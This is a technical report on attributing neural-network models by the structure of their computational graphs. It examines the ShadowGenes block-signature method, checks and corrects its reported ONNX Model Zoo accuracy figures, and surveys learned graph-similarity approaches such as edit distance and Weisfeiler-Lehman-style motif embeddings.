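# Identifying copied neural networks from the structure of their computational graphs

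## What a computational graph records and what it means to copy a model

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple operations, such as multiplying matrices and adding vectors. It contains millions or billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Training a large network takes a great deal of data and computing time, but copying a trained one only requires downloading it. Developers share trained networks, or models, on public websites such as Hugging Face, and anyone who downloads a model can rename it, publish it again or build it into a product. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), a study of how public models descend from one another, concludes that most models in current repositories are poorly documented and lack the information needed for attribution.

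An investigator who doubts a model's stated origin has to examine the model itself, for example its structure, meaning which operations it performs and how they feed one another. *ShadowGenes* (Schulz and Evans, 2025) describes a method for doing this. Schulz and Evans got the idea while testing a detector for malicious tampering, according to their post for their employer, the security company HiddenLayer. They had downloaded over 50,000 models for the tests and noticed, while looking through diagrams of them, that they could recognise a model's family by eye, without its name or documentation. It is harder to tell this way whether somebody copied a model, because many people train their own networks from the same published design.

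### Architecture, weights and file

A released model consists of an architecture, a set of weights and a file. The architecture specifies the operations, their connections and their sizes. The weights are the numbers the network learned in training. The file stores the architecture, the weights or both in a serialization format, along with descriptive labels.

Programmers can easily reproduce a model's architecture without its weights. Hugging Face's documentation page *RoBERTa* lists a default configuration for the language model of that name, with 12 layers, a hidden size of 768 (the length of the vector that represents each piece of text inside the network) and a vocabulary of 50,265 text fragments. A programmer can build a complete RoBERTa from that configuration alone, but its weights are random and it has no skill until someone trains it or loads the published weights with a separate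 command.

The labels in a model file are its least reliable part. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open format for moving models between software tools, has fields for the author and the licence, but its specification makes both optional and keeps them separate from the description of the computation. Anyone who has the file can change these fields without affecting the model's outputs. They can also change the names of individual operations, which are only for diagnostics.

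### The graph and its repeated parts

A computational graph is a directed graph whose nodes are a model's operations and whose edges carry data between them. Each node is labeled with an operator, the kind of operation it performs, such as Conv for a convolution (a small filter that slides across an image), MatMul for a matrix multiplication, or Add for an addition. Formally, the graph is a triple $G = (V, E, \ell)$, where $V$ is the set of nodes, $E \subseteq V \times V$ is the set of edges, and $\ell$ assigns an operator to each node. The graph must also be acyclic, meaning that no path along the edges leads back to its starting node. Models with loops still meet this requirement in ONNX, which represents a loop as one node containing a smaller graph.

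The ONNX documentation uses linear regression, $y = xa + c$, as a small example. Its graph has two nodes, a MatMul that multiplies the input $x$ by $a$ and an Add that adds $c$, with one edge from the first to the second. The coefficients $a$ and $c$ are the weights, and ONNX can store them as named arrays that feed the nodes, in the same file as the graph. Two people who fit this regression to different data will get different coefficients but the same graph, and this is also true for a graph with a thousand nodes.

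ResNet, a family of image-recognition networks, shows where the repetition comes from. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, wanted to train very deep networks, which until then had become less accurate as layers accumulated. Their remedy was to let each small group of layers compute a correction to its input instead of a whole new output. A unit of the network computes

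$$y = F(x) + x,$$

where $F$ is the work of a few layers and the added $x$ arrives by a shortcut that skips them. In the deeper ResNets the unit has three convolutions: the first narrows the data, the second filters it and the third widens it again, hence the name "bottleneck". As a graph, the unit begins where its input splits in two. One branch runs Conv → Relu → Conv → Relu → Conv, where Relu is an operator that replaces negative numbers with zero. The other branch is the shortcut and usually contains nothing. Both end at an Add node, a final Relu follows, and its output splits again at the start of the next unit. (The original design also has a normalization step after every convolution, but software that exports a model to ONNX can fold that step into the convolution, as Schulz and Evans observed in their ResNet-50 graph.)

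ResNet-50 stacks sixteen of these units in four groups of 3, 4, 6 and 3, so the same arrangement of operators occurs sixteen times in its graph. A pattern of connected nodes that recurs in this way is a repeated subgraph. Two sets of nodes have the same pattern if their nodes can be paired so that each pair shares an operator and every edge within one set has a counterpart in the other.

This definition has to ignore sizes. The convolutions in the first group of ResNet-50 output 64, 64 and 256 channels, and those in the last group output 512, 512 and 2,048, so a comparison that required equal sizes would find four different patterns where a reader of the diagram sees one. Even when sizes are ignored, the copies are not identical. Where a unit increases the number of channels, the shortcut cannot pass its input through unchanged, and one of the two solutions that He and colleagues considered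 adds a convolution to the shortcut. With that solution, the first unit of each group differs from the rest.

The contents of its repeated unit identify a ResNet more than the number of repeats does. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both arrange their units in groups of 3, 4, 6 and 3, but each unit has two convolutions in ResNet-34 and three in ResNet-50. ResNet-101 uses the same bottleneck unit as ResNet-50 and repeats it 33 times.

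How much of a model a computational graph records depends on how the graph is built. An ONNX file records operators along with sizes and other fixed settings. Schulz and Evans keep only each node's identifier, name, operator and connections. This makes models from different formats comparable, but it discards the weights and every size that might distinguish two members of a model family.

### Families and derivatives

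The field's vocabulary is not settled. Schulz and Evans use "architecture" broadly for a whole style of network, such as the convolutional network or the transformer (the design behind most language models). This report uses it in the narrower sense given above, the complete design with its sizes, but keeps their other terms. A model family is a named group of models that share a design, such as ResNet. A model type is the task, such as image recognition, and quite different families can perform the same task. A derivative is a family that builds on the design of another family.

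Their example of a derivative is RoBERTa, which takes its design, but not its weights, from BERT, an earlier language model from Google. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) set out to replicate BERT's training and find out which choices in it mattered. They wrote their own implementation and ran their own training, eventually on 160GB of text against BERT's 16GB. Their main model has nearly the same design as the larger version of BERT, with 24 layers, a hidden size of 1,024 and 16 attention heads (parallel units that relate words to one another). However, they expanded the vocabulary from about 30,000 text fragments to about 50,000, which added roughly 20 million weights.

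The graphs of BERT and RoBERTa are hard to tell apart. Schulz and Evans found that the key difference was an additional branch near RoBERTa's input, and they suggest that it could reflect "dynamic masking", which hides a new selection of words each time a sentence appears in training. This seems unlikely, because masking changes the text that goes into the network and adds no operation to the network itself. A more likely explanation is in the RoBERTa code that Hugging Face distributes, which reuses BERT's input stage with what its programmers describe as a "tiny tweak". The code calculates the position number of each text fragment by counting the fragments that are not padding. These counting steps are operations on the input, so they should appear in the graph as a branch. If so, the branch that distinguishes the two families comes from how programmers chose to number positions and is unrelated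 to how either model was trained.

### Ways of copying a model

The simplest way to copy a model is to upload the same file under a new name. A copier can also convert the file to another format, which rewrites the graph using that format's operators and may round the weights. A third method is fine-tuning, in which the copier changes the weights by training the model further on new data, usually for a particular task. All three methods require the weights, which are not very hard to steal. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to protect models, notes that around 60% of providers who distribute models protect them with licences or encryption, and that determined attackers can still crack these protections.

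Distillation needs no access to the weights. The copier sends inputs to the original model and trains a second model to give the same answers. Sun and colleagues describe an attacker who builds a pirated copy this way from the answers of a paid online service. Finally, anyone can read a published design, build it and train it from scratch. RoBERTa is very nearly an example of this, with BERT as the published design. It is doubtful whether this last case counts as copying, but it belongs on the list because its graph looks like that of a copy.

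| What the copier does | Does the architecture carry over? | Do the weights carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads the file under a new name | Yes | Yes |
| Converts the file to another format | Yes, though the operators may differ | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Fine-tunes the model | Yes, often with a new final layer | Yes, as a starting point that training then shifts |
| Distils the model | Only if the copier chooses the same design | No |
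| Rebuilds a published design and trains it afresh | Yes | No |

Most of the difficulty in identifying copies by structure comes from the cases in two rows. A fine-tuned model contains somebody else's weights, but its graph can be identical to that of a model trained from scratch. Distillation can produce a model whose graph is completely different from the original's, even though everything the new model learned came from the original.

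Real histories also mix these forms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which maps some two million models on Hugging Face, also covers merges, in which someone combines the weights of several models into one. A merged model has more than one parent, so its ancestry does not form a tree. The paper finds that merges are considerably rarer than other forms of reproduction.

### Four claims an investigator may want to support

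The weakest claim is that two models belong to the same family, and a shared pattern of operators is reasonable evidence for it. For example, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are in the same family because both repeat the bottleneck unit.

Showing that two models have the same architecture in every dimension requires more evidence. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 repeat the unit a different number of times, and BERT and RoBERTa have vocabularies of different sizes. An investigator therefore needs a graph that records sizes as well as operators.

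Two models share weight lineage if the weights of one descend from those of the other through some chain of training and conversion. *Neural Lineage* (2024) formalizes the fine-tuning case. Given a model $f_c$ and a set of candidates $f_p^{(1)}, \dots, f_p^{(M)}$, the task is to find the candidate that someone fine-tuned to produce $f_c$. Identical architectures don't establish shared lineage, because two teams that followed the same paper would also produce them.

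Unauthorised copying is the strongest claim and the one that disputes are usually about. It requires showing which model came from the other, because if two models share weights, either could be the original. *Witness Overlap* (2026), which proposes a method for ordering related models, treats this as a separate stage of the inquiry because evidence that two models are related does not determine which came first. The claim also requires showing that the copying was done without permission, since many fine-tuned models on public websites are copies that their original makers invited. Permission depends on licences and contracts, which no analysis of the model can supply.

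These claims are ordered by how much an investigator must prove, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. For example, someone who fine-tunes a stolen model and replaces its final layer has copied the weights but changed the architecture. Someone who distils a model in breach of a contract may have done wrong without copying any weights.

### How a structural fingerprint differs from a hash and a watermark

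Software investigators have a standard tool for recognising copies, the file hash, which is a short string computed from all the bytes of a file. Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical, which is stronger evidence of copying than any resemblance between graphs. But changing even one byte produces a different hash, so entering a new author's name in an ONNX file, converting the model to another format or training it further prevents a match.

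A watermark survives more, but the owner has to plan for it. Sun and colleagues describe a typical scheme in which the owner picks a secret key $K$ and a message $b$, a string of bits, and trains the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda \mathcal{L}_R,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_0$ measures errors on the model's real task, $\mathcal{L}_R$ measures how far the bits that $K$ extracts from selected weights are from $b$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The owner can later apply the key to a suspect model and see whether the message comes out. The scheme alters the model, and it does nothing for the many models that went out into the world without a watermark.

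A fingerprint, by contrast, relies on properties the model already has, so an investigator can take one from any model at any time. Most of the fingerprints that Sun and colleagues survey are behavioural. For example, the owner might collect inputs on which the model only just prefers one answer to another, and check whether a suspect model answers them in the same way. A good fingerprint of this kind should match pirated copies but not individually trained models, which Sun and colleagues define as models that differ in at least one of initial weights, training settings, structure or training data.

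A structural fingerprint cannot meet that standard, because two models that share a design and differ only in their initial weights count as individually trained but have identical graphs. Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, but it leaves a structural fingerprint largely intact because the fingerprint doesn't depend on the weights.

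## How block signatures identify a model family

Schulz and Evans developed ShadowGenes, which searches a model's computational graph for signatures from a library. Each signature is a short description of the pattern of operators that marks one model family. The method grew out of their detector for ShadowLogic, an attack that their team at HiddenLayer revealed in October 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *ShadowLogic Attack Targets AI Model Graphs to Create Codeless Backdoors*, the attacker edits a model's graph to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour of the attacker's choosing, without program code. The detector searched for signatures of such edits. Schulz and Evans adapted it because the search it used to find malicious branches can also find the repeated unit of a ResNet.

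ShadowGenes needs only the suspect model's graph to match hand-written signatures, so an investigator doesn't have to run the model, find its training data or obtain the model it may derive from. The investigator can also point to the nodes that produced a match, so anyone can check it by eye.

The library is also quick to extend. While Schulz and Evans were writing up the method, a new language model called ModernBERT appeared on Hugging Face. As they expected, their BERT signatures did not match it. Within an hour they had written two new signatures, one for the model's attention mechanism (the part of a transformer that relates words to one another) and one for its attention mask, which marks the positions the mechanism should ignore.

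### Cutting the graph into blocks

ShadowGenes first reduces the model file to a format-neutral graph of operators and connections. It works with any format that stores a computational graph, and Schulz and Evans list ONNX, TensorFlow, CoreML, OpenVINO and Caffe. The graph leaves out weights, sizes and each operation's fixed settings (its attributes), such as the width of a convolution's filter.

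The next step groups the nodes into blocks. A block is a run of connected nodes with no branching or merging inside it. Let $d^+(u)$ be the number of nodes that receive the output of node $u$, and $d^-(v)$ the number of inputs to node $v$. An edge from $u$ to $v$ lies inside a block exactly when

$$d^+(u) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad d^-(v) = 1.$$

If either number is larger, one block ends at $u$ and another starts at $v$.

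If constants counted as inputs, a Mul node that doubles its input would look like a place where two branches merge, because it takes both the data and the number 2. ShadowGenes therefore leaves constants out of $d^-$ and out of the blocks. This makes the blocks longer and leaves less to search through.

ShadowGenes finds the blocks with a depth-first search, which follows one path through the graph as far as it can before going back to the last split to try another. The first pass starts from the model's inputs. Some branches start from a stored value instead and join the main flow later, so a second pass begins a new search at every node that the first pass missed. ShadowGenes then links two blocks if the last node of one feeds the first node of the other, which produces a smaller graph whose nodes are blocks.

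In ResNet-50, nothing enters or leaves the branch Conv → Relu → Conv → Relu → Conv partway, so its five nodes form one block. The Add node starts a new block because it has two inputs. The Relu after it ends that block because the Relu's output splits at the start of the next unit. A standard unit therefore contributes two blocks, one with five nodes and one with two. The empty shortcut contributes only an edge from one Add–Relu block to the next.

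The shortcut in the first unit of each group contains a convolution, which forms its own block. The sixteen units give 32 blocks, the four shortcut convolutions add four, and the layers before the first unit form one more. The layers after the last unit join its Add–Relu block because nothing branches there, so the network's roughly 120 operators form 37 blocks in total.

### Describing a pattern and searching for it

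A signature is a small graph of blocks, stored as text. An analyst writes it after studying a diagram of a model in a viewer such as Netron. It lists the blocks, the edges between them, and a number called `min_repeats`, which is the fewest times the pattern must occur in the model.

Each block in a signature lists its operators in order. The wildcard `?` stands for any one operator, and `*` for any number, including none. The analyst can allow a choice between two operators. A range called `repeats` sets how many times in a row the list may occur. With a range of 1 to 2, the list Mul, Add matches both Mul → Add and Mul → Add → Mul → Add. Edges also have a minimum number of repeats, for designs such as Inception, an image-recognition family in which several similar branches run side by side.

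The one signature that Schulz and Evans print in full is for DeBERTa, a language model that improves on BERT and RoBERTa by changing the attention mechanism:

| Block | Operators | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ConstantOfShape | Blocks 1 and 2 |
| 1 | Mul, Equal | Block 2 |
| 2 | Where | Block 3 |
| 3 | Expand | Block 4 |
| 4 | GatherElements, then Add or Transpose | (end) |

The pattern occurs several times within each layer, in parallel branches of the attention mechanism. This repetition helped the analysts notice it, but the signature sets `min_repeats` to 1, so a single occurrence anywhere is enough for a match. Blocks 0 to 3 appear to be generic steps that export software writes whenever a program expands an array to a larger shape. If so, only the GatherElements step comes from DeBERTa's own design.

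To search for a signature, ShadowGenes first checks that each of its blocks occurs somewhere in the model. It then takes every block in the model that fits the signature's starting block and tries to trace the rest of the pattern from there. Write $M(s, b)$ for the claim that the part of the signature from block $s$ onwards matches the model at block $b$. The pseudocode amounts to this recursive rule:

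$$M(s,b) \iff b \text{ fits } s \ \text{ and, for every edge } s \to t, \text{ some edge } b \to c \text{ has } M(t,c).$$

Here $s \to t$ is an edge in the signature and $b \to c$ is an edge between blocks of the model. Tracing ends at the signature's last block. Once tracing has succeeded from `min_repeats` starting points, ShadowGenes reports a match and stops counting.

This test is looser than subgraph isomorphism, a strict comparison in which each block of the signature pairs with exactly one block of the model. The rule above does not record which blocks have been paired, so two paths that meet at one block in the signature can match paths in the model that end at two different blocks with the same operators.

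For example, suppose a signature for the residual unit has two paths from one Add–Relu block to the next, one through the convolutions and one direct. The rule would also accept a network in which the convolutions end at one Add node and the shortcut ends at a different one. Such a network never adds the correction to the original input, so it has no residual unit. The rule also lets one branch in the model satisfy two identical branches in the signature.

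This probably matters little for ordinary models, because few real designs contain such near misses. The loose rule also takes much less computation. The working software may be stricter than the published pseudocode, which contains some mistakes. For instance, the line that should collect a model's input nodes collects every node that is not an input, and another line sets the required number of repeated edges one too low.

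### Why different ResNets match one signature

The ResNet signature has three blocks. In the original version, the middle block was the five-operator sequence from the bottleneck unit, and the outer two were presumably the Add–Relu blocks on either side of it. This version missed too many ResNets. Schulz and Evans traced the problem to the smaller models, such as ResNet-18, whose units have two convolutions instead of three. In these models, the middle block is Conv → Relu → Conv, and the outer blocks are the same as in ResNet-50.

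The `repeats` range cannot fix this, because it repeats a whole list. Repeating the list Conv, Relu once or twice leaves out the final Conv. Schulz and Evans instead put a `*` in the middle block, and the signature then matched models of both sizes. The wildcard makes the signature less specific, since it now covers both ResNet-34 and ResNet-50.

ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 also match alike because `min_repeats` is only a lower limit. If the signature includes the shortcut as an edge between the outer blocks, the first unit of each group fails to match because its shortcut passes through a convolution. That leaves 12 of the 16 units in ResNet-50 and 29 of the 33 in ResNet-101, or possibly one fewer in each, because the classifier layers share a block with the last Add node. Any `min_repeats` up to eleven therefore gives the same result for both models. A program could distinguish them by reporting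 the full count instead.

In their post for HiddenLayer, Schulz and Evans list as one benefit of the method that it can flag models that carry a particular licence but do not trace back to the publisher. This use needs more than a family match, because if the publisher's model is a ResNet-50, everyone else's ResNet-50 matches too. A signature can still contradict a description, for example when a file described as a language model matches ResNet.

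Leaving out attributes can also hide differences between families. ResNeXt derives from ResNet, but the middle convolution in each ResNeXt unit processes its channels in separate groups. ONNX stores the number of groups as an attribute of an ordinary Conv node, so the standard ResNeXt unit has the same operators in the same order as the bottleneck unit. Schulz and Evans nevertheless treat ResNeXt as a separate family and report that ShadowGenes correctly identified all three ResNeXt models. Those models may differ from ResNet in some other operator, or the software may use information that the paper doesn't mention.

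### Families that share their parts

Some families have no single pattern of their own. VisionTransformer, which applies the transformer design to images, consists of parts that also occur in other transformers. Schulz and Evans identify such families with "combo" signatures, sets of signatures that are each too general to use alone. ShadowGenes reports the family only if it finds every member of the set in the same model.

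The VisionTransformer set has four members: the activation function inside each layer (which keeps the layer from being purely linear), the unbranched run of operators that leads to the output, and two other sub-components of the network. Analysts can reuse these parts, and the activation pattern in particular occurs in many transformers. As Schulz and Evans describe it, the rule requires the four parts to be present but does not specify how they connect to one another, so a file that contained several networks could in principle satisfy it without containing a VisionTransformer.

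Derivatives need more specific signatures because they keep most of the original design. ResNet's derivatives are fairly easy to separate because they add structure visible in the graph. RetinaNet, which detects objects in images, begins with a ResNet and then splits into several parallel branches. HighResolutionNet runs convolutions at several resolutions in parallel.

BERT's derivatives are harder to tell apart. The first BERT signature also matched BigBird and RoBERTa, so Schulz and Evans had to look for small differences. They found that RoBERTa has an extra branch near the input and that ELECTRA, which uses BERT's design with a different training task, has extra operators after the first normalization step. ELECTRA also sends its final normalization straight to the output, while BERT sends one copy through a further layer. BigBird has additional branches and a Tanh operator in its activation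 function, a pattern found in no other model that Schulz and Evans analysed.

The BigBird signature shows that a marker can be incidental to a model's design. BigBird's main innovation is sparse attention, which lets it process longer texts than BERT, whose full attention compares every word with every other. Yet Schulz and Evans found the same flow of operators in the attention part of both graphs, and distinguished them by the activation function. Tanh occurs in a common approximation of GELU, the activation function that BERT uses, so the signature may detect only which formula BigBird's programmers chose. If so, it could match a BERT that uses the approximation and would miss a BigBird that uses the exact formula.

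For models that match no specific signature, Schulz and Evans wrote broad ones to match models related to a family. Two of these are single blocks from the part of the graph that prepares the attention mask, and they matched many of the BERT derivatives in the test set. Another matches RoBERTa derivatives. Two more match Conv together with certain activation functions, and together they matched almost all of the ResNet models. Schulz and Evans do not say how many unrelated models these signatures also matched. The number could be large, because a convolution followed by Relu is common across image-recognition networks.

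A match with a broad signature is evidence that two models share components, but it does not show which design came first. Schulz and Evans found that their signature for BART, a language model that can generate text, also matched BERT models, and that their BERT signature matched BART models. We know BART is the later design because its makers described it as a generalisation of BERT and other models.

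Signatures can also match different parts of one model to different families. Schulz and Evans ran theirs on about 50,000 ONNX files from Hugging Face, including a model that reads text from images. Its early layers matched ResNet. Its later layers, which contain LSTM (long short-term memory) operators for processing sequences, matched Sequencer2D. Schulz and Evans infer that the model analyses an image and then turns the result into a sequence, and that someone could work this out without knowing the model's purpose.

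This is a reasonable inference about the model's task, but it is weaker as a claim about the model's family. Sequencer was designed to classify images, and nothing suggests that the developers of the text reader drew on it. They more likely used LSTM operators because text is a sequence. The match with Sequencer2D is best understood as the detection of a component. HiddenLayer got a similarly general result when it later ran its signatures on a DeepSeek language model and found an attention mechanism and a multilayer perceptron, both standard parts of a transformer.

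### The test on the ONNX Model Zoo

Schulz and Evans tested their signatures on the ONNX Model Zoo, a public collection of trained models in ONNX format, sorted into classes that correspond roughly to families. They counted 1,483 models in 104 families and wrote signatures for 101 of them. ShadowGenes could assign each model to only one family. It made 1,430 correct assignments and seven wrong ones.

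Schulz and Evans also give the results for each family, which makes it possible to check the overall rates:

| Measure | Printed value | How it arises | Value from the family results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models identified correctly | 96.42% | 1,430 ÷ 1,483 | 93.3% (1,430 ÷ 1,533) |
| Average rate across families | 97.49% | Mean of 101 rates | 97.49% |
| Precision | 99.51% | 1,430 ÷ (1,430 + 7) | 99.51% |
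| False positive rate | 0.47% | 7 ÷ 1,483 | 0.46% (7 ÷ 1,533) |

The discrepancy arises because the 101 families add up to 1,533 models, not the printed 1,483. The family results seem more trustworthy than the printed total, since their correct assignments add up to exactly 1,430 and their rates average exactly 97.49%. That average requires a score of 80% for DPN, an image-recognition family, which matches its count of 12 out of 15, although the paper prints 100%. ShadowGenes therefore probably identified 93.3% of the models.

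Schulz and Evans divided the number of wrong matches by the number of models, so their false positive rate is the share of models assigned a wrong family. Normally the rate is the number of wrong matches divided by the number of chances to make one. Each model in the test could have wrongly matched any of 100 signatures, which gives about 150,000 chances and a rate of about 0.005%.

Neither version shows how often ShadowGenes assigns a family to a model whose real family is missing from the library, because the results cover only the 101 families with signatures. Such models are common in practice because developers keep publishing new designs.

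ShadowGenes failed on 103 of the 1,533 models but made only seven wrong assignments, so it must have assigned no family to at least 96 of those 103. When it did name a family in this collection, it was nearly always right. An investigator who wants to avoid false accusations should prefer missed identifications to wrong ones.

The failures are concentrated in a few families:

| Family | Identified correctly | Rate |
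|---|---|---|
| MNASNet | 8 of 15 | 53% |
| VisionTransformerRelPos | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| MlpMixer | 18 of 24 | 75% |
| EfficientNet | 135 of 166 | 81% |

EfficientNet accounts for 31 of the 103 failures. Schulz and Evans also list four of the seven false positives under EfficientNet and the other three under ResNet. They do not explain why these families are difficult. Three of them, MNASNet, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet, may be difficult because they are all image-recognition families built for efficiency, with repeated units that widen the data, filter every channel separately and narrow the result. Many of their differences are in sizes and attributes, which ShadowGenes discards. A signature loose enough to cover every MNASNet may therefore also match the similar families, while a tighter one will miss some MNASNets.

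### Whether the results would hold for other models

The main weakness of the test is that Schulz and Evans improved their signatures on the same models they report results for. They added the ResNet wildcard because early tests missed small ResNets, and they narrowed the BERT signature because it matched BERT's derivatives. They also adjusted signatures that failed on files with an older opset (a numbered version of ONNX's list of allowed operators), which raised the true positive rate by fifty percent in several families.

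These changes were all sensible, but the final scores measure how well the signatures fit models that Schulz and Evans had already studied. A better test would fix the signatures first and then run them on new models. They had a small opportunity to do this with ModernBERT, but they do not report how its two new signatures performed on other files.

Schulz and Evans also changed some of the labels. One class in the collection, ByobNet (short for "bring your own blocks"), contains ResNets and members of several other families. When the ResNet signature matched one of these ResNets, the match counted as an error. They relabelled the models in such classes according to the first part of each file name. The change is defensible, since the original labels were too coarse and the new ones follow an existing naming convention. Still, they made it after seeing the errors, and it improved their results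 considerably.

Of the 101 families, 46 have three models or fewer, and ShadowGenes scored 100% on every one of them. The average of 97.49% gives each family equal weight, so these 46 families make up nearly half of it even though they contain only 116 models. The average for the other 55 families is 95.4%. The small families include BERT, BigBird, ELECTRA, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, which have thirteen models between them and are among the most interesting cases for telling a design from its derivatives.

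Some of these are the same model exported more than once. ONNX Model Zoo's *legacy_models*, a copy of the collection on Hugging Face, includes the opset in its file names, and its three GPTNeoX files are one model exported with opsets 16, 17 and 18. In the test, 28 families have three models each, the number that exporting one design this way would produce. The Hugging Face copy also has a folder named "skip" that contains LEConv, a network for analysing graphs, at opsets 16 and 18, which would explain why only one LEConv appears in the results.

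If most of the collection follows this pattern, the 1,533 files could represent little more than 500 different models. Repeated exports are useful for testing whether a signature works across several opsets, but they add very little evidence that it can identify a family, because the underlying network is the same each time.

The test covers a narrower range of models than the number of families suggests. The skipped files on Hugging Face include exports of the language models GPT-2, GPT-J and BioGPT, and none of these families is in the results. GPTNeoX is the only GPT-style family in the test, and it is represented by a single model. The results are mostly evidence about image-recognition networks and older BERT-type language models.

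All the files were in ONNX format, and the newer ones came from one automated process. AMD's *All New ONNX Model Zoo Powered by TurnkeyML* (2023) introduces the software, which converts models from PyTorch, a widely used programming library. It lists standardisation among the software's benefits, but standardisation is a drawback in a test of signatures because models on public websites come from many people with different tools. Schulz and Evans show that the repeated unit of ResNet-50 is recognisable in CoreML and TensorFlow diagrams, but they report no identification rates for those formats. Their run on 50,000 files from Hugging Face was closer to real conditions, but they report only examples from it and no error rate.

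It is also unclear how much the blocks and edges contribute, because Schulz and Evans do not compare ShadowGenes with a baseline that only counts how often each operator occurs in a model and ignores the connections. Such a baseline might do quite well on this collection if a Tanh in the right place is enough to identify BigBird and LSTM operators are nearly enough to identify Sequencer. Schulz and Evans acknowledge that ShadowGenes needs testing on a broader dataset, and they suggest combining it with fingerprints of a model's weights.

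HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in these results. Schulz and Evans say in their post that the technique is patent-pending and that the company plans to include it in its products in 2025. This is no reason to disbelieve the numbers, and other researchers could repeat the test because the models are public. But they would first have to write a hundred signatures, since the paper gives only DeBERTa's in full. Nobody outside the company appears to have done this.

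## Learning structural similarity instead of writing signatures

A hand-written signature either matches a model or does not, so it cannot rank models by similarity. It also cannot identify a model from a family that no analyst has described. Several research groups have therefore tried to measure how similar two graphs are, usually by training a neural network.

### Counting the edits between two graphs

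The most direct measure of how similar two graphs are is graph edit distance, which *Learning-based Efficient Graph Similarity Computation via Multi-Scale Convolutional Set Matching* (2018) defines as the smallest number of edits that turn one graph into the other. An edit inserts or deletes a node or an edge, or changes a node's label.

For example, a residual unit is Conv → Relu → Conv → Relu → Conv in ResNet-50 and Conv → Relu → Conv in ResNet-34. Turning the first into the second means deleting two nodes and the three edges that touch them, then inserting one edge to reconnect the remaining nodes. That makes six edits per unit, or 96 for sixteen units. ResNet-50 also has one more shortcut convolution, which takes four edits to remove, so the distance between the two networks is at most 100.

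The edit distance between networks built by stacking a repeated unit mostly reflects their difference in depth. ResNet-101 has 17 more units than ResNet-50, each with seven nodes and eight edges, so the distance between them is at least 255. By this measure, ResNet-50 is much closer to ResNet-34 than to ResNet-101, even though ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 share a repeated unit.

*Convolutional Set Matching for Graph Similarity* (2018) points out that many graph distances are NP-hard, which means that nobody knows how to compute them quickly for all large graphs. *Parameter Prediction for Unseen Deep Architectures* (2021) avoids this problem by using a neural network to turn each graph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the graph, and measuring the distance between embeddings. The paper uses this method to compare ResNet-50 with ResNet-34, a ResNet-50 without shortcuts, and a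 vision transformer.

### Relabelling nodes by their neighbours

*Neural Architecture Retrieval* (Pei, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a search system built on embeddings. A user submits a model and gets back a ranked list of similar ones. The system first looks for repeated subgraphs, called motifs, to stop depth from dominating the comparison.

They find these by relabelling the nodes in rounds. In each round, every node gets a new label that stands for the list of its neighbours' current labels, and nodes with the same list get the same label. In the simplest version, a node's neighbours are its parents (the nodes that feed it) and operators don't count. Here is how it works on a graph with two small residual units, each with one convolution:

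| Node | Operator | Parents | Label after round 1 | Parents' labels | Label after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relu | none | A | none | A |
| 2 | Conv | 1 | B | A | D |
| 3 | Add | 1, 2 | C | A, B | E |
| 4 | Conv | 3 | B | C | F |
| 5 | Add | 3, 4 | C | C, B | G |
| 6 | Relu | 5 | B | C | F |

After round 1, each node's label records only how many parents it has. The labels, in node order, are A B C B C B. The sequence B C occurs once in each unit, so it is a motif.

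After round 2, the labels are A D E F G F. The two units no longer match, because each label now covers two steps back and only the second unit has another unit before it. In a longer stack, the second unit and all later ones would still match one another, but each further round would separate one more unit at the start. The number of rounds must therefore be small compared with the number of units.

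Pei and colleagues write this rule using the columns of a matrix that records which nodes feed into which. Taken literally, the formula also compares the parents' positions, so two copies of a unit would never get the same labels. The working version presumably ignores positions, as the table does.

The procedure closely resembles the Weisfeiler-Lehman algorithm, which dates from 1968 and which *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) describes as a heuristic for deciding whether two graphs have the same pattern of connections. It updates the label $c(v)$ of each node $v$ by the rule

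$$c^{(t+1)}(v) = \text{HASH}\big(c^{(t)}(v), \{\{c^{(t)}(u) : u \in N(v)\}\}\big),$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$ and HASH gives a different label to every different input. The double braces mean that the order of the neighbours doesn't matter but repeats count.

Unlike the rule in the table, this one includes the node's own current label. This matters once operators are the starting labels, because it separates node 4, a Conv, from node 6, a Relu. Weisfeiler-Lehman also runs until the labels settle and then compares two whole graphs, while Pei and colleagues stop after a fixed number of rounds and look for repeats within one graph.

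Two graphs are different if their final labels differ, but matching labels don't prove that the graphs are the same, as *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* (2025) explains. For example, if the labels take only a node's parents into account, an Add node can get the same label whether its shortcut starts at the node that feeds its convolution or at a different node with the same label. The loose search rule in ShadowGenes has a similar weakness.

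Neural networks that process graphs have the same limit. In most of them, each node repeatedly updates a list of numbers using those of its neighbours. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) states the known result that such a network cannot separate two graphs that Weisfeiler-Lehman labels identically, unless it receives extra information about the nodes. Training can teach the network which differences matter, but not how to detect one that the relabelling misses.

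### From repeated subgraphs to a ranked list

Once they have the motifs, Pei and colleagues use a graph convolutional network (GCN), a simple network of the kind just described, to turn each motif into an embedding. They build a smaller graph whose nodes are the motifs and connect any two motifs that share an edge in the original graph. Another GCN turns this smaller graph into one embedding for the whole model.

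They train these networks by contrastive learning, which rewards a network for giving similar embeddings to things that belong together and different embeddings to things that don't. At the level of motifs, each motif belongs with its own surroundings in the graph and not with the surroundings of other motifs. At the level of whole models, members of the same family belong together. The training minimises

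$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\log \frac{\sum_{i} e^{d(H, H_i^{+})}}{\sum_{i} e^{d(H, H_i^{+})} + \sum_{j} e^{d(H, H_j^{-})}},$$

where $H$ is the embedding of one model, the $H_i^{+}$ are those of models in its family, the $H_j^{-}$ are those of other models, and $d$ measures similarity. The loss is small when a model is close to its relatives and far from everything else. Pei and colleagues add a second loss that penalises the network for predicting the wrong family.

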